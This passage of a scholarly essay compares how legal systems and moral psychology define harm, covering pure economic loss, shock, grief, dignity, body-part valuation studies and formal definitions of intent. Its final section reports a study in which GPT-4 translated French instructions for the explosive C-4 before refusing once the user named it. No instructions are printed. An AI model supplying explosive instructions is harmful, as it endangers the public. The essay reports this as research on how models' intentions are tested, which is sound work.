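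| Profit on that metal, £400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Profit on four more batches, £1,767 | No | No | Yes |
| Total | £768 | £768 | £2,535 |

Bussani and Palmer's survey covered thirteen legal systems. They kept the phrase "pure economic loss" out of the hypothetical cases, because some of the systems don't use it. Parisi, Palmer and Bussani (2005), in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*, summarise the answers:

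| Who loses money, and how | Compensated | Unsettled | Not compensated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A factory, when someone cuts a power cable | 6 | 0 | 7 |
| A sports club, when someone injures its star player | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Someone who bears the cost of damage to another person's property, for example under a contract | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Businesses, when an accident closes a motorway or market | 1 | 3 | 9 |
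| Someone harmed by a lawyer's or notary's mistake | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Someone harmed by an auditor's mistake | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The six systems that compensate the factory are France, Belgium, Greece, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands. The seven that don't are England, Scotland, Germany, Austria, Portugal, Sweden and Finland. Both groups include civil-law countries, so that classification is a poor predictor of the result. In *General conclusions of the study*, Bussani and Palmer (2003) counted seventeen recoveries in France, thirteen in Belgium, seven in Portugal and one in Sweden across all the cases in the survey.

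Even within one country, harms that are compensated can differ only slightly from harms that are not. When a channel became impassable, Germany's BGH treated the trapping of a boat inside it as an interference with property, according to the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*. The owner received no compensation for contracts he lost because the channel was closed.

### Unlimited liability or a lesser harm

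None of these judges denied that the factories had lost money. Lord Denning, who gave the leading judgment in *Spartan Steel*, said openly that the question was one of policy. Electricity boards weren't liable for such losses, so he thought contractors shouldn't be either. He warned that there might be no end of claims, some of them false, since a firm could easily blame the power cut for a machine that had been idle anyway. He thought it better for many people to bear a small loss each than for one contractor to bear the total. He regarded people who suffered physical damage as the deserving cases, and said that most others accept power cuts as a fact of life. They "do not go running round to their solicitor" but try to make up the loss by working more the next day.

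Lord Justice Edmund Davies dissented. The £1,767 was just as direct and foreseeable as the £400. A careless person can also face ruinous claims for physical damage, and nobody thinks that is a reason to refuse those claims.

The German judges also worried about the number of claims. In 1976 the BGH pointed out that a power cut affects everyone and can cause widespread financial loss. In the 1958 case the cable served only two businesses beyond the break, so there was no risk of a flood of claims, but the court still refused compensation. It reasoned partly that the cable could equally have supplied other customers, and partly that judges shouldn't create a general protection for economic interests that the code had left out. In 1976 it conceded that the line between physical and economic damage was "somewhat surprising", but considered itself bound by it.

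Perhaps these judges also consider financial loss a lesser harm. Tony Weir, an English tort scholar whom Parisi and colleagues quote, wrote that liberty, land, reputation and wealth are all good interests, "but they are not equally good". Parisi and colleagues object that every system in the survey compensates financial loss when someone inflicts it deliberately or when it follows from physical damage to the claimant.

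A legal system could rank money below bodies and protect it only against the worst conduct, so the point about deliberate loss isn't decisive. The point about physical damage is stronger. In Spartan Steel, the same firm lost profits of £400 and £1,767 in the same power cut. If profits matter less than property, it is hard to see why the firm should recover the £400 but not the £1,767. A wish to limit claims explains the difference better, since few customers suffer physical damage when the power fails.

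The answers about motorways also suggest that fear of unlimited liability helps explain which losses are compensated. Of the six systems that compensate the factory, only France clearly compensates people who lose money when a motorway closes, which is likely to affect many more claimants. But this fear can't be the whole explanation, because only two systems clearly compensate the sports club, even though there is only one club to compensate.

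Parisi and colleagues offer an economic explanation. Suppose Spartan Steel loses £1,767 in profit, but a rival with a spare furnace takes over the orders and earns an extra £1,500. Society is only £267 worse off, and they argue that the contractor should pay no more than that. They think the injured player's wages already reflect most of what he is worth to the club. If the driver pays both the player's lost wages and the club's losses, the driver pays for much of the same loss twice.

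This is a reasonable argument about what the rule should be, but it doesn't fit well with what courts do. Parisi and colleagues say that a very large majority of systems compensate the factory and refuse the club, as the theory predicts. But in their own table of thirteen systems, only Belgium, Greece and the Netherlands clearly do so. France and Italy compensate both, and seven systems compensate neither.

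History probably explains some of the rest. Bussani, Palmer and Parisi, in a longer paper with the same title, report the legal historian James Gordley's view that the rule against compensation arose by accident in England and Germany in the late nineteenth century. They doubt this, but it would explain why neighbouring countries with similar economies disagree. A French and a German judge could then agree on what happened to the factory and still reach opposite verdicts, because the French judge inherited a general clause and the German judge inherited a list.

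### Shock and grief

In January 2014, two girls aged nine and twelve saw their father collapse in the street and die of a heart attack. They developed psychiatric illnesses and sought compensation, claiming that a hospital had carelessly failed to diagnose his heart disease fourteen months earlier. In *Paul v Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust* (2024), the UK Supreme Court rejected their claim by six votes to one, even though it assumed for the purpose of argument that the hospital had been careless.

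English law had already restricted such claims after the Hillsborough stadium disaster of 1989. A relative must have a recognised psychiatric illness and close ties of affection with the victim, and must have been present at the event or its immediate aftermath. In *Paul* the court added that the event must be an accident, such as a crash, and that a death from untreated disease isn't one. The majority thought a doctor's responsibility to a patient doesn't normally extend to protecting the family from seeing the patient die. The girls would probably have had a claim for the same illness if a careless driver had killed their father in front of them, so the judges' distinction concerns who is responsible for the illness.

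German judges have moved in the opposite direction. They used to compensate a relative's mental illness only if it went beyond what relatives normally suffer on learning that a family member has been harmed. In December 2022 the BGH abandoned this condition in the case of a father who became ill after learning that a man had sexually abused his young daughter. The father hadn't witnessed the abuse. A disturbance that doctors would regard as an illness is now enough. The BGH had already accepted in 2019 that medical negligence can give rise to such claims.

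Legal systems differ on who can claim compensation for grief without illness. Since 2017, German law has granted a bereavement payment to people who were especially close to someone who was killed. Judges use about €10,000 as a guide, and the law presumes closeness for spouses, parents and children. England has had a fixed payment since 1983, which ministers set at £15,120 in 2020, but only spouses, long-term partners and the parents of an unmarried child under eighteen can claim it. French courts compensate loss of affection under the general clause, without a fixed list of relatives, and also compensate people close to a victim who survives with serious injuries. In 1962 the Cour de cassation approved compensation for a man's sorrow at the death of his horse, Lunus.

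If the hospital's carelessness did cause the father's death in *Paul*, the family's claims would differ as follows:

| Claim | England | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| The girls' psychiatric illness | No | Yes | Yes |
| The girls' grief | No | Bereavement payment | Compensation for affection |
| Their mother's grief | Fixed payment | Bereavement payment | Compensation for affection |

The girls could still claim in England for the financial support they had lost. English legislators evidently accept that a death causes grief, since they let a widow claim damages for it, and they probably don't think a nine-year-old grieves less. They more likely kept the list narrow so that claims would be few and simple.

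### Insult and dignity

Roman law had an action for *iniuria*, which covered blows and other offensive treatment. South African courts still use its descendant, the *actio iniuriarum*, to protect people's bodies, reputations and dignity. The claimant needn't have lost money or fallen ill, but the wrongdoer must generally have acted intentionally. In *Le Roux v Dey* (2011), three schoolboys pasted the faces of their principal and deputy principal on to a picture of two naked men. South Africa's Constitutional Court awarded the deputy principal 25,000 rand and an apology. Most of the judges thought the boys had damaged his reputation. Two thought nobody would have believed the picture, but that it had injured his dignity.

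England has no general action for insult. In *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003), prison officers had strip-searched a mother and her adult son, who were visiting a relative, without following the rules. The House of Lords refused to recognise a general tort of invading privacy. The son received compensation for battery because an officer had touched him, but his mother, whom nobody had touched in a way that counted as battery, received nothing. The European Court of Human Rights later awarded them €3,000 each. English judges protect dignity through particular torts, including battery, false imprisonment, libel and, more recently, misuse of private information, but they have no general category to cover the gaps.

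French and German judges have such categories, but they also have to consider free speech. Knetsch explains that they balance a person's privacy against the public's interest in information, the French under the heading of fault and the Germans mainly under unlawfulness. In France, a claimant alleging defamation or insult in the press can't rely on the general clause and has to meet the stricter conditions of an 1881 statute.

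In these cases, intention affects how blameworthy the wrongdoer is, but it can also help determine whether there was an injury at all. Someone who steps on your foot by accident hurts you as much as someone who does it on purpose, but an accidental insult may be no insult once you understand what the speaker meant.

### Japan, China and Somali customary law

Japan's Civil Code borrowed from both France and Germany. Article 709 is a general clause, but it requires an intentional or negligent violation of another person's right, a phrase that Knetsch calls almost a copy of Germany's § 823. Legislators added "legally protected interest" in 2004, codifying what judges had long done. Article 710 extends compensation to non-financial damage, whether the wrongdoer infringed someone's body, liberty, reputation or property.

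In 2000 Japan's Supreme Court applied these rules to doctors who had given a Jehovah's Witness a blood transfusion during liver surgery. She had told them that she would refuse blood even if she would die without it. The doctors thought she needed the transfusion to survive, and she lived for about another five years. If they were right, she was better off by the usual counterfactual comparison, at least in terms of survival. The court still upheld compensation of 550,000 yen because the doctors hadn't told her that they might use blood, which deprived her of the chance to decide whether to have the operation.

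Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, makes a person liable if he is at fault, infringes another's civil rights or interests, and causes damage. Article 1183 allows compensation for serious mental distress after an infringement of personal rights. It also covers distress at the loss of an object with special personal meaning, but only if the wrongdoer acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Such an object might be the only photograph of someone's dead parents. A photographer who lost it through ordinary carelessness would have to pay for the object but not for the distress.

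Under Somali customary law (*xeer*), groups of male kin agree in advance what they will pay each other for particular wrongs, and each group's members pay together. The anthropologist I. M. Lewis, who did fieldwork in northern Somaliland in the 1950s, described separate kinds of compensation for killing, wounds and insult. Payment for insult, known as *xaal*, is an ordinary part of the system, which makes sense where a family's honour affects its safety and its marriages. In Germany, such compensation was a late addition. Because *xeer* has no general clause or central code and particular groups agree the payments between themselves, the amount owed for the same insult may depend on who is involved.

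### Attempts at a common European list

European scholars have twice tried to write down which harms tort law should cover. The *Principles of European Tort Law* (2005) rank protected interests in Article 2:102. Life, bodily and mental integrity, dignity and liberty get the most extensive protection. Property gets extensive protection, and purely economic interests may get less. Under the same article, an interest may receive more protection against intentional harm, which is how the systems in Bussani and Palmer's survey treat financial loss.

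This ranking fits most of the evidence. Every legal system described here compensates people for careless injuries to their bodies and property. They compensate less reliably for mental illness caused by someone else's injury, for grief and for lost profits, and the outcome often depends on how the wrongdoer behaved or how close the claimant was to the victim. Dignity doesn't fit the ranking well. The *Principles* put it beside life, but English law protects only parts of it, and South African law generally protects it only against intentional harm. The ranking seems to be a better description of what European scholars value than of what courts compensate.

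The other attempt, the Draft Common Frame of Reference of 2009, has a longer list. *Legally Relevant Damage* (Simonović 2020) analyses the separately published version, which names eleven kinds of "legally relevant damage" to a person, property or rights. Other losses can also count if they result from a violation of a right or an interest worthy of legal protection. This combines a German list with a French general clause, but the general clause leaves judges to decide what is "worthy", the question they already disagreed on. Neither document is binding law.

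The European Union has had more success with a narrower subject, defective products. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces one from 1985, makes producers liable without proof of fault. It covers death, bodily injury, "medically recognised" damage to psychological health, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

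Even this common list leaves out harms on which national laws disagree. The directive lets each country decide how far to compensate non-financial loss, and according to its preamble, pure economic loss and breaches of privacy don't by themselves create liability under it. For example, a family may have a claim against the producer under the directive if a defective AI system erases their photographs, but they would have to rely on some other law if it published them.

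## How people rank harms and how far they stretch the word

Every legal system described so far compensates people for bodily injuries caused by carelessness, so lost limbs and eyes are a good place to look for agreement about harm. Lawmakers have set compensation for these injuries for thousands of years, and researchers can compare the amounts with one another and with what people think today.

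### Prices for parts of the body

Wee, Sznycer and Krems (2025) recruited 614 people online in the United States and India for *Laws about bodily damage originate from shared intuitions about the value of body parts*. They analysed the answers of 509, excluding people who had failed an attention check or studied medicine or law. The participants rated 34 body parts and functions, such as one foot, both hands, a canine tooth and the hearing in one ear, and then each of the five fingers.

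Each participant answered only one of seven questions. Some said how hard it would be to get by without each body part. Others said how angry they would be with an acquaintance whose recklessness caused them to lose it, or how much an employer should pay a worker who lost it. The researchers compared the answers with the compensation set by five legal codes, but did not show participants those amounts.

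| Code | Date | Measure of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Law of Æthelberht (Kent) | About 600 | Shillings paid to the victim |
| Guta lag (Gotland) | About 1220 | Fine in marks |
| Workers' compensation, Indiana | Modern | Dollars |
| Workers' compensation, South Korea | Modern | Days of the worker's own pay |
| Workers' compensation, United Arab Emirates | Modern | Percentage of the payment for a death |

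Americans' and Indians' ratings of difficulty each correlated with Indiana's payments at 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. On average, ratings in the two countries correlated with each other at 0.86, and the five codes correlated with each other at 0.87. Ratings of anger correlated less closely with Indiana's payments, at 0.78 for Americans and 0.68 for Indians. Perhaps lawmakers based payments more on lost function than on outrage, though the difference between the anger and difficulty correlations could be due to chance.

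This agreement is about order and shows almost nothing about amounts. Suppose one code sets payments of 10 shillings for a finger, 50 for a hand and 100 for an arm. A code that sets them at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 correlates with it perfectly. So does a code that sets them at 1,010, 1,050 and 1,100, although its payment for a finger is almost as large as its payment for an arm.

The correlations also compare averages over thirty or forty people, and averages can agree closely even when individuals don't. Wee and colleagues report that the consistency of these averages was 0.98 in the United States and 0.72 in India. If *R* is the consistency of an average and *n* the number of people in it, a standard formula gives the consistency of one person's ratings:

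*R* ÷ (*n* − (*n* − 1) × *R*)

- With about 40 Americans per question, this is 0.98 ÷ (40 − 39 × 0.98) ≈ 0.55.
- With about 32 Indians, it is 0.72 ÷ (32 − 31 × 0.72) ≈ 0.07.

These estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over the seven questions, but the Indian participants seem to have agreed with one another very little. Some may have been careless, since they earned 35 cents for rating almost 40 items in English. Careless answers tend to cancel out in an average, so the attentive participants could still share the order that the averages show. The study is much better evidence about groups than about whether any two people agree.

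Some of the comparisons were also easy, such as losing both hands versus losing one. But the results were similar when the researchers removed every item that involved more than one body part. Participants' judgments about the fingers also broadly matched the codes, with the thumb worth more than the little finger. With only five items, however, many of those correlations were not statistically significant.

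Wee and colleagues suggest that people may have an evolved psychology for valuing body parts. They accept that people could instead learn these values from experience, since legs and eyes have the same uses everywhere. Either explanation would make people unusually likely to agree about bodily injury, because the uses of a leg differ much less between Kent and Korea than the uses of a good reputation.

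### Offences from Eshnunna and Tang China

Old criminal codes are a harder test because crimes depend more on local institutions. *The origins of criminal law*, a 2020 study by the psychologist Daniel Sznycer and the legal scholar Carlton Patrick, drew offences from the Laws of Eshnunna (a Mesopotamian city-state of about 3,800 years ago), China's Tang Code (about 1,400 years old) and Pennsylvania's modern criminal code. The participants came from the United States and India, according to *New study offers clues to origin of laws*, a statement from UCF, Patrick's university.

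The Eshnunna offences that the researchers describe in an article for The Conversation include biting out a man's eye, seizing a boat by fraud, and failing to restrain an aggressive ox that then kills a slave. Without seeing the original punishments, some participants set a fine for each offence and others set a prison sentence. The offences they considered more serious tended to carry heavier punishments in the ancient code.

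Some historical penalties also didn't match modern judgments of severity. Under the Tang Code, a master who killed an innocent slave faced a year of penal servitude or could pay 20 *chin* of copper instead. Someone who beat a person to death in a fight faced strangulation or a payment of 120 *chin*. Modern participants thought killing the slave was very serious. The Tang lawmakers plainly regarded death as a serious harm, since they executed people for causing it, but they thought a slave's death mattered less. Eshnunna's law made a similar distinction. The owner of a dangerous ox had to pay 40 shekels of silver if it killed a free man and 15 if it killed a slave.

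Sznycer and Patrick propose in *Hammurabi in the genome* that the psychology of justice combines universal principles with "open parameters" that each society sets. That may be right, but it is hard to test until someone specifies which parameters are open and how much they can vary. If the value of a victim's life is one of them, very different criminal laws could fit the same principles.

The choice of codes may also have favoured agreement. Sznycer and Patrick needed punishments on a single scale, so they ruled out codes that mix penalties such as exile and burning, and from Eshnunna they used offences punished by fines in silver. This excluded a wife's adultery, which Eshnunna punished with death and many people today would not punish at all.

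### Agreement about core crimes

In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice*, a study of modern crimes, Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short crime stories by the punishment deserved. They found that people's views coincide across demographic groups when the wrong is physical aggression, taking something without consent or cheating in a transaction. *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (Jones, Robinson and Kurzban, 2007) reports how closely the rankings agreed, using Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings.

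| Task | Kendall's *W* |
|---|---|
| Ranking 24 crimes by deserved punishment | 0.95 |
| Comparing the brightness of groups of spots | 0.95 |
| Travel-magazine readers ranking eight destinations | 0.52 |
| Economists ranking the top ten economics journals | 0.40 |
| Economists ranking the top twenty | 0.095 |

The comparison with economists is a little unfair, because they were ranking journals that are all near the top, whereas a petty theft and a murder differ greatly in seriousness. Economists would agree much more about a list that ran from a leading journal to a student newsletter. The researchers also built the crime stories from principles they expected nearly everyone to accept, for example that a worse injury deserves more punishment and that harming someone on purpose is worse than doing so recklessly. Even so, participants had to combine several of these principles across 24 cases,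 and it is impressive that they agreed so closely.

Agreement fell when a second study covered other crimes. Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) list drunk driving, drug offences, date rape, prostitution, abortion and bestiality among the subjects of disagreement in *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*. They also stress that people agree on relative blame, while each society chooses its own maximum penalty. A burglar will get a lighter sentence in a society whose worst punishment is fifteen years in prison than in one that executes murderers, even if both give burglary the same rank among crimes.

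The legal scholars Donald Braman, Dan Kahan and David Hoffman objected in *Some Realism about Punishment Naturalism (with Responses)* that other research shows deep disagreement over which acts are wrong and how wrong they are. Robinson and colleagues answered that they had never claimed agreement about everything. They define the "core" as whatever people of different backgrounds agree on. Stealing a clock radio from a car is in the core. If the thief takes the ashes of the owner's father instead, people will agree less about how bad the theft was, because they differ about what the ashes are worth.

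Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010), in *A Core of Agreement*, replied that a core defined in this way can't help with the disputes people actually have. Americans agree that murder is terrible, but they disagree about whether it is murder when a battered woman kills her sleeping husband, or when a man kills an attacker he could easily have fled. They also disagree about whether sharing a song with friends is theft.

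Both sides seem to be right about different things. People do agree on how to rank clear cases, though they might not have. But these cases are clear partly because the researchers removed whatever people argue about. For example, someone can know that murder is worse than theft without knowing which killings count as murder.

### Wrongs without an obvious victim

Rankings look much less universal when they include breaches of religious duty. Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, in *Culture and moral development*, interviewed Brahman and "Untouchable" families in Bhubaneswar, a Hindu temple town in eastern India, and families in a university neighbourhood of Chicago. Brahman children aged eight to ten thought the worst of 39 possible offences was for an eldest son to have his hair cut and eat chicken the day after his father's death, which few Americans would consider an offence at all.

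The Indian participants also treated rules about food, dress and the roles of men and women as binding on everyone, while Americans regarded some of these rules as conventions. The anthropologist Richard Shweder, who led the study, concluded that morality in Bhubaneswar covers much more than harm, rights and justice.

The psychologist Elliot Turiel and two colleagues thought the difference came mainly from factual beliefs. One of the offences was a widow eating fish. People in Bhubaneswar believed that fish stimulates a woman's sexual appetite, so a widow who ate it would act on her urges and offend her dead husband's spirit. They therefore believed the act harmed someone, while Americans did not. Since Americans also think it wrong to hurt one's husband, both groups might share a morality based on harm but disagree about the effects of eating fish.

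Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993), in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, tested whether all morality concerns harm by using stories in which nobody seemed to get hurt. In one, a woman cleans her toilet with an old flag, and in another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. Everything happens in private, so no passer-by can take offence. The researchers asked 360 adults and children from richer and poorer communities in Philadelphia and two Brazilian cities, Porto Alegre and Recife, whether somebody should stop or punish the act and whether it would be wrong everywhere. If all morality concerns harm, people who see no harm in a story should answer no to both questions.

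Students at elite universities mostly treated the acts as matters of custom or taste. Most other participants, especially in Brazil, condemned them as moral wrongs. How much a story bothered these participants predicted their judgement better than how harmful they thought the act was. Haidt has since written that social class mattered much more than nationality in these judgements.

In *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt reports that participants claimed somebody was harmed 38 per cent of the times they heard one of these stories. He says that cultural differences grew when these answers were set aside, whereas Turiel's explanation implies that they should have shrunk.

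This is good evidence that people can condemn an act without believing it harms anyone, but much weaker evidence that they mean different things by "harm". A woman in Recife may say that the flag hurt nobody and that someone should still stop its owner. She agrees with the Philadelphia student about the harm but disagrees about whether an act has to be harmful to be wrong. An observer who assumed that people in Recife see harm in everything they want to stop would misunderstand many of them.

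### Perceived harm and concept creep

The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray doubt that people condemn acts they regard as harmless. In their theory of dyadic morality, the basic pattern behind every moral judgement is an agent who intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The harm only has to be perceived, and the victim may be a nation, a soul or the person's own future self. In an earlier experiment, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward asked Americans about supposedly harmless wrongs, and people under time pressure named more victims. The researchers took this as a sign that people perceive victims quickly rather than inventing them afterwards to justify their judgement.

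If Schein and Gray are right, people everywhere use one pattern, and cultures differ in whom and what they fit into it. It is hard to tell whether people disapprove of an act because they see harm in it or see harm because they already disapprove. Braman and colleagues cite Mark Alicke's work on blame as evidence that people's norms can also affect how much harm they see. Avani Sood and John Darley found that Americans who wanted to punish an offensive act saw more harm in it when they were told that the law required harm for punishment. Judging an act harmful quickly doesn't show that the perception of harm came first, because disapproval can be quick too.

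The theory also risks becoming true by definition. If damage to somebody's soul counts as harm, a researcher can find harm behind almost any prohibition, and the claim that people condemn what they perceive as harmful then rules out little. Haidt's participants who said that nobody was harmed are a problem for the theory unless independent evidence shows that they perceived a victim.

What counts as harm also expands over time. In 2016 the Australian psychologist Nick Haslam called this "concept creep" and described it in psychologists' use of terms such as "abuse", "bullying", "trauma" and "prejudice". Some terms expand horizontally, to new kinds of cases. Bullying once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by a stronger child against a weaker one, and researchers later extended the term to offices and the internet. Terms also expand vertically, to milder cases. In 1980 the American psychiatric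 manual described traumatic events as generally outside the range of usual human experience, a description that later editions dropped.

One possible cause is that people adjust their standards to what they see around them. David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of faces and asked which looked threatening. As threatening faces became rarer, people started to call milder ones threatening. Others shifted in the same way when judging whether research proposals were unethical. But these shifts happened within a single session, while Haslam describes changes over decades, which campaigners, lawyers and insurers may also have influenced.

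Concept creep widens the range of things people call harm, but it does not necessarily change how they rank them. A psychologist in 1980 and one today could both rank a bombing above a car crash and a car crash above a cruel remark, and still disagree about which of these count as traumatic. The wider meaning does make the word less informative. Someone who hears only that a man "harmed" his colleague now has to consider more things he might have done.

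### Disagreements that information could settle

People who disagree about whether an act harmed anyone may differ on what hurts, who counts as a victim, or what causes what. More information helps with some of these disagreements much more than with others.

| Point in dispute | Example | What information could show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hurts | A thief takes a father's ashes | How much the family grieves | How far the law should count a loss that depends on what the ashes mean to them |
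| Who counts as a victim | A Tang master kills his slave | Very little, since nobody doubted that the slave was dead | How much the slave's life was worth |
| What causes what | A widow eats fish | Whether fish increases desire | Whether a dead husband can be offended |

Disputes about causes look the most likely to be resolved, but only some causal beliefs can be tested. An experiment could show the people of Bhubaneswar that eating fish has no effect on desire, and they might then let widows eat it. But they also believe that the dead mind when widows eat fish, which no experiment could disprove.

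People can also accept ordinary facts without changing their beliefs about witchcraft. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported in 1937 that the Azande of central Africa knew that termites make granaries collapse. They used witchcraft to explain why a granary fell just when particular people were sitting under it, so more facts about termites would not have addressed their belief. Someone who believes that a neighbour has killed a child by witchcraft may see attacking the neighbour as defending the next child. He can fully agree with his critics that killing children is harmful.

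People who watch the same events may judge the danger differently, partly because of their values. Braman and colleagues showed about 1,350 Americans a police video of a high-speed chase in which an officer rammed a fleeing driver's car. Most thought the driver had put the public at serious risk, but viewers with more egalitarian and community-minded values were more likely to disagree.

Information does least to settle disagreements about who counts as a victim. *The evolution of morality and its rollback* points out that laws have often protected only some people. Slaves usually had no legal protection against their masters, and in many societies women and children had none against assault by husbands or parents. The lawmakers who left them out could see their injuries as well as anyone. Facts can matter when people doubt that a creature can suffer, as some do with fish, but people rarely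 doubted that slaves or wives could.

Attitudes to honour violence show that such disagreements extend even to the core crimes. *Making Sense of Honor Killings* (Aksoy and Szekely, 2025) cites a survey of ninth-grade students in Jordan in which about 40 per cent of boys and 20 per cent of girls thought it justified to kill a female relative who had dishonoured the family. In a nationally representative survey in Kuwait, 33 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women strongly agreed that physical violence was a justified punishment for adultery. Those who approve may well understand that the woman is harmed, but they may think that she harmed the family first or has lost her claim to protection.

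The same figures show why a culture should not be treated as having one view. Most of the Jordanian students did not think the killing justified, and girls, who were the likelier victims, were half as likely as boys to think it was. A single figure for "Jordanian opinion" would have hidden that difference. Wainryb, in *Moral Development in Culture*, argues that people with more and less power in a society often have different experiences and goals, and that descriptions of a culture's shared values tend to hide the people who resent or resist them. Gray and his colleagues have found a milder division among Americans. Liberals see a larger difference than conservatives do in how vulnerable marginalised and powerful people are to harm.

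## Intent and harm in formal definitions and language models

People learn their ideas of harm and accident from those around them. An AI system can learn them from human writing, or its designers can give it formal definitions. Anyone who writes such a definition has to settle questions that ordinary speech leaves open, such as whether someone intends a death they foresee but don't want.

### Formulas for intention

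Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start from the idea that someone intends an outcome if he wouldn't have acted had that outcome been settled anyway. To apply the test, we fix the outcome as his action would have left it, and ask whether some other action would then be at least as good for him:

value of acting ≤ value of the alternative, with the outcome fixed as if he had acted

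If the agent is unsure what will happen, the values are averages weighted by the probabilities he assigns. The outcome must also belong to the smallest set of outcomes that passes the test, which excludes irrelevant side effects. Finally, he intends only the result he likes best among those he thinks possible. If a patient dies in a risky operation, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but didn't intend the death.

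Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applied this test to the man who bombs a plane for the insurance money. The payout is worth 100 to him, and going shopping instead is worth 1. Ashton lets the deaths have any negative value, and we use −20 here.

| What happens | Value to him |
|---|---|
| He plants the bomb | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| He goes shopping | 1 |
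| He goes shopping, and the insurer pays anyway | 1 + 100 = 101 |
| He goes shopping, and the plane explodes anyway | 1 + 100 − 20 = 81 |
| He goes shopping, and the people on board die anyway without a payout | 1 − 20 = −19 |

He intends the payout, because he would rather go shopping if the money were coming anyway (101 against 80). He also intends the explosion, his means of getting the money, because he would rather go shopping if it were going to happen anyway (81 against 80). Under this formula, he doesn't intend the deaths, because he would still plant the bomb if everyone on board were going to die anyway (80 against −19 for shopping).

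That result depends on how finely we divide up events. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop, where it will hit one man and stop. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, whoever pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has a single variable for both, the same person intends the death. They suggest that a single variable makes sense when someone can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. By the same reasoning, a modeller who treats "the plane explodes and everyone dies" as one event would conclude that the bomber intends the deaths. Choosing the variables therefore settles part of the moral question, even though the formula looks objective.

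Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic idea but correct a fault in it. They imagine a video app whose algorithm shows addictive clips to keep people watching. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which serves the algorithm's objective even better, but the algorithm can't influence whether this happens. Under the earlier definition, the algorithm intends people to "watch" only when they fall asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Ward and colleagues count only outcomes that the agent believes it can affect. In their insurance case, which has the same structure as the bomb case, Bob burns down his garage for the money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. They conclude that he didn't intend to destroy the car, and say that their definition covers only direct intent.

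In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), Ashton sought definitions that match criminal law and added oblique intent. An agent obliquely intends a side effect if the agent is almost certain that it will follow from the action, or that it will occur if the action achieves its aim. If the bomb has only a 1.5 per cent chance of going off, the deaths are very unlikely given the action but certain if the bomber gets his payout, so he obliquely intends them. This definition is close to the one the Law Commission proposed for England in 1993.

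| Test | Deaths from a reliable bomb | Deaths from a 1.5 per cent bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: would he act even if the deaths were settled anyway? | Not intended | Not intended |
| Ward and colleagues: much the same question | Not intended | Not intended |
| Ashton: are the deaths almost certain given the action? | Intended | Not intended |
| Ashton: are the deaths almost certain if he gets the payout? | Intended | Intended |

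The bomber knows and wants the same things in every entry in the table. A designer who adopts Ward and colleagues' formula is choosing to count only purpose as intent, while one who adopts Ashton's oblique intent is choosing to treat foresight as enough. Ashton's definition is also easier to apply, because it doesn't require knowing what the agent values.

Ashton's definition of direct intent is surprisingly broad, however. It covers any result that the agent can foreseeably cause if he aims at it or if he had an alternative that was less likely to cause it. Ashton defends the second condition by arguing that it reflects how courts infer aims from conduct. Read literally, it makes the deaths on the plane directly intended, since the agent could have gone shopping instead and killed nobody. It also covers harm caused by a street racer who could have braked, so it fails to distinguish intention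 from recklessness.

None of these formulas includes the attitude that German courts look for, but Reinhard Frank's old test would be easy to write as a formula. Suppose winning a race is worth 10 to a driver, killing someone is worth −50, and he puts the chance of a death at 5 per cent. Racing is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 to him, so he races. If the death were certain, racing would be worth −40 and he would not race, so on Frank's test he is only negligent. The bomber would act even if the deaths were certain, so he has intent.

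### Inferring intentions from behaviour

A formula that depends on an agent's beliefs and values is hard to apply to a language model, because researchers cannot observe these directly. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version, in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. If its behaviour changes, the system intended that outcome under this definition.

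Ward and colleagues tried this on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A user who thinks he is having a heart attack asks whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 tells him to call for help and not to treat himself. When he adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin. They take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to get medical attention.

The test worked less well in another example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named C-4, or the word may have shifted its priorities from helpfulness to avoiding harm. The test works only if guaranteeing the outcome changes nothing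 else, but even a small change in wording often affects language models in other ways.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) avoids this difficulty by applying Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design. An outcome then counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This is probably easier to establish, but it concerns the developers' intentions rather than the system's.

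### Side effects, motives and blame

Researchers can also study how language models judge other people's intentions. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) lists as earlier work a 2024 study by Almeida and colleagues on the psychological structure of models' judgements. Developers have since replaced the models of that period several times, so the 2024 results are mainly of historical interest.

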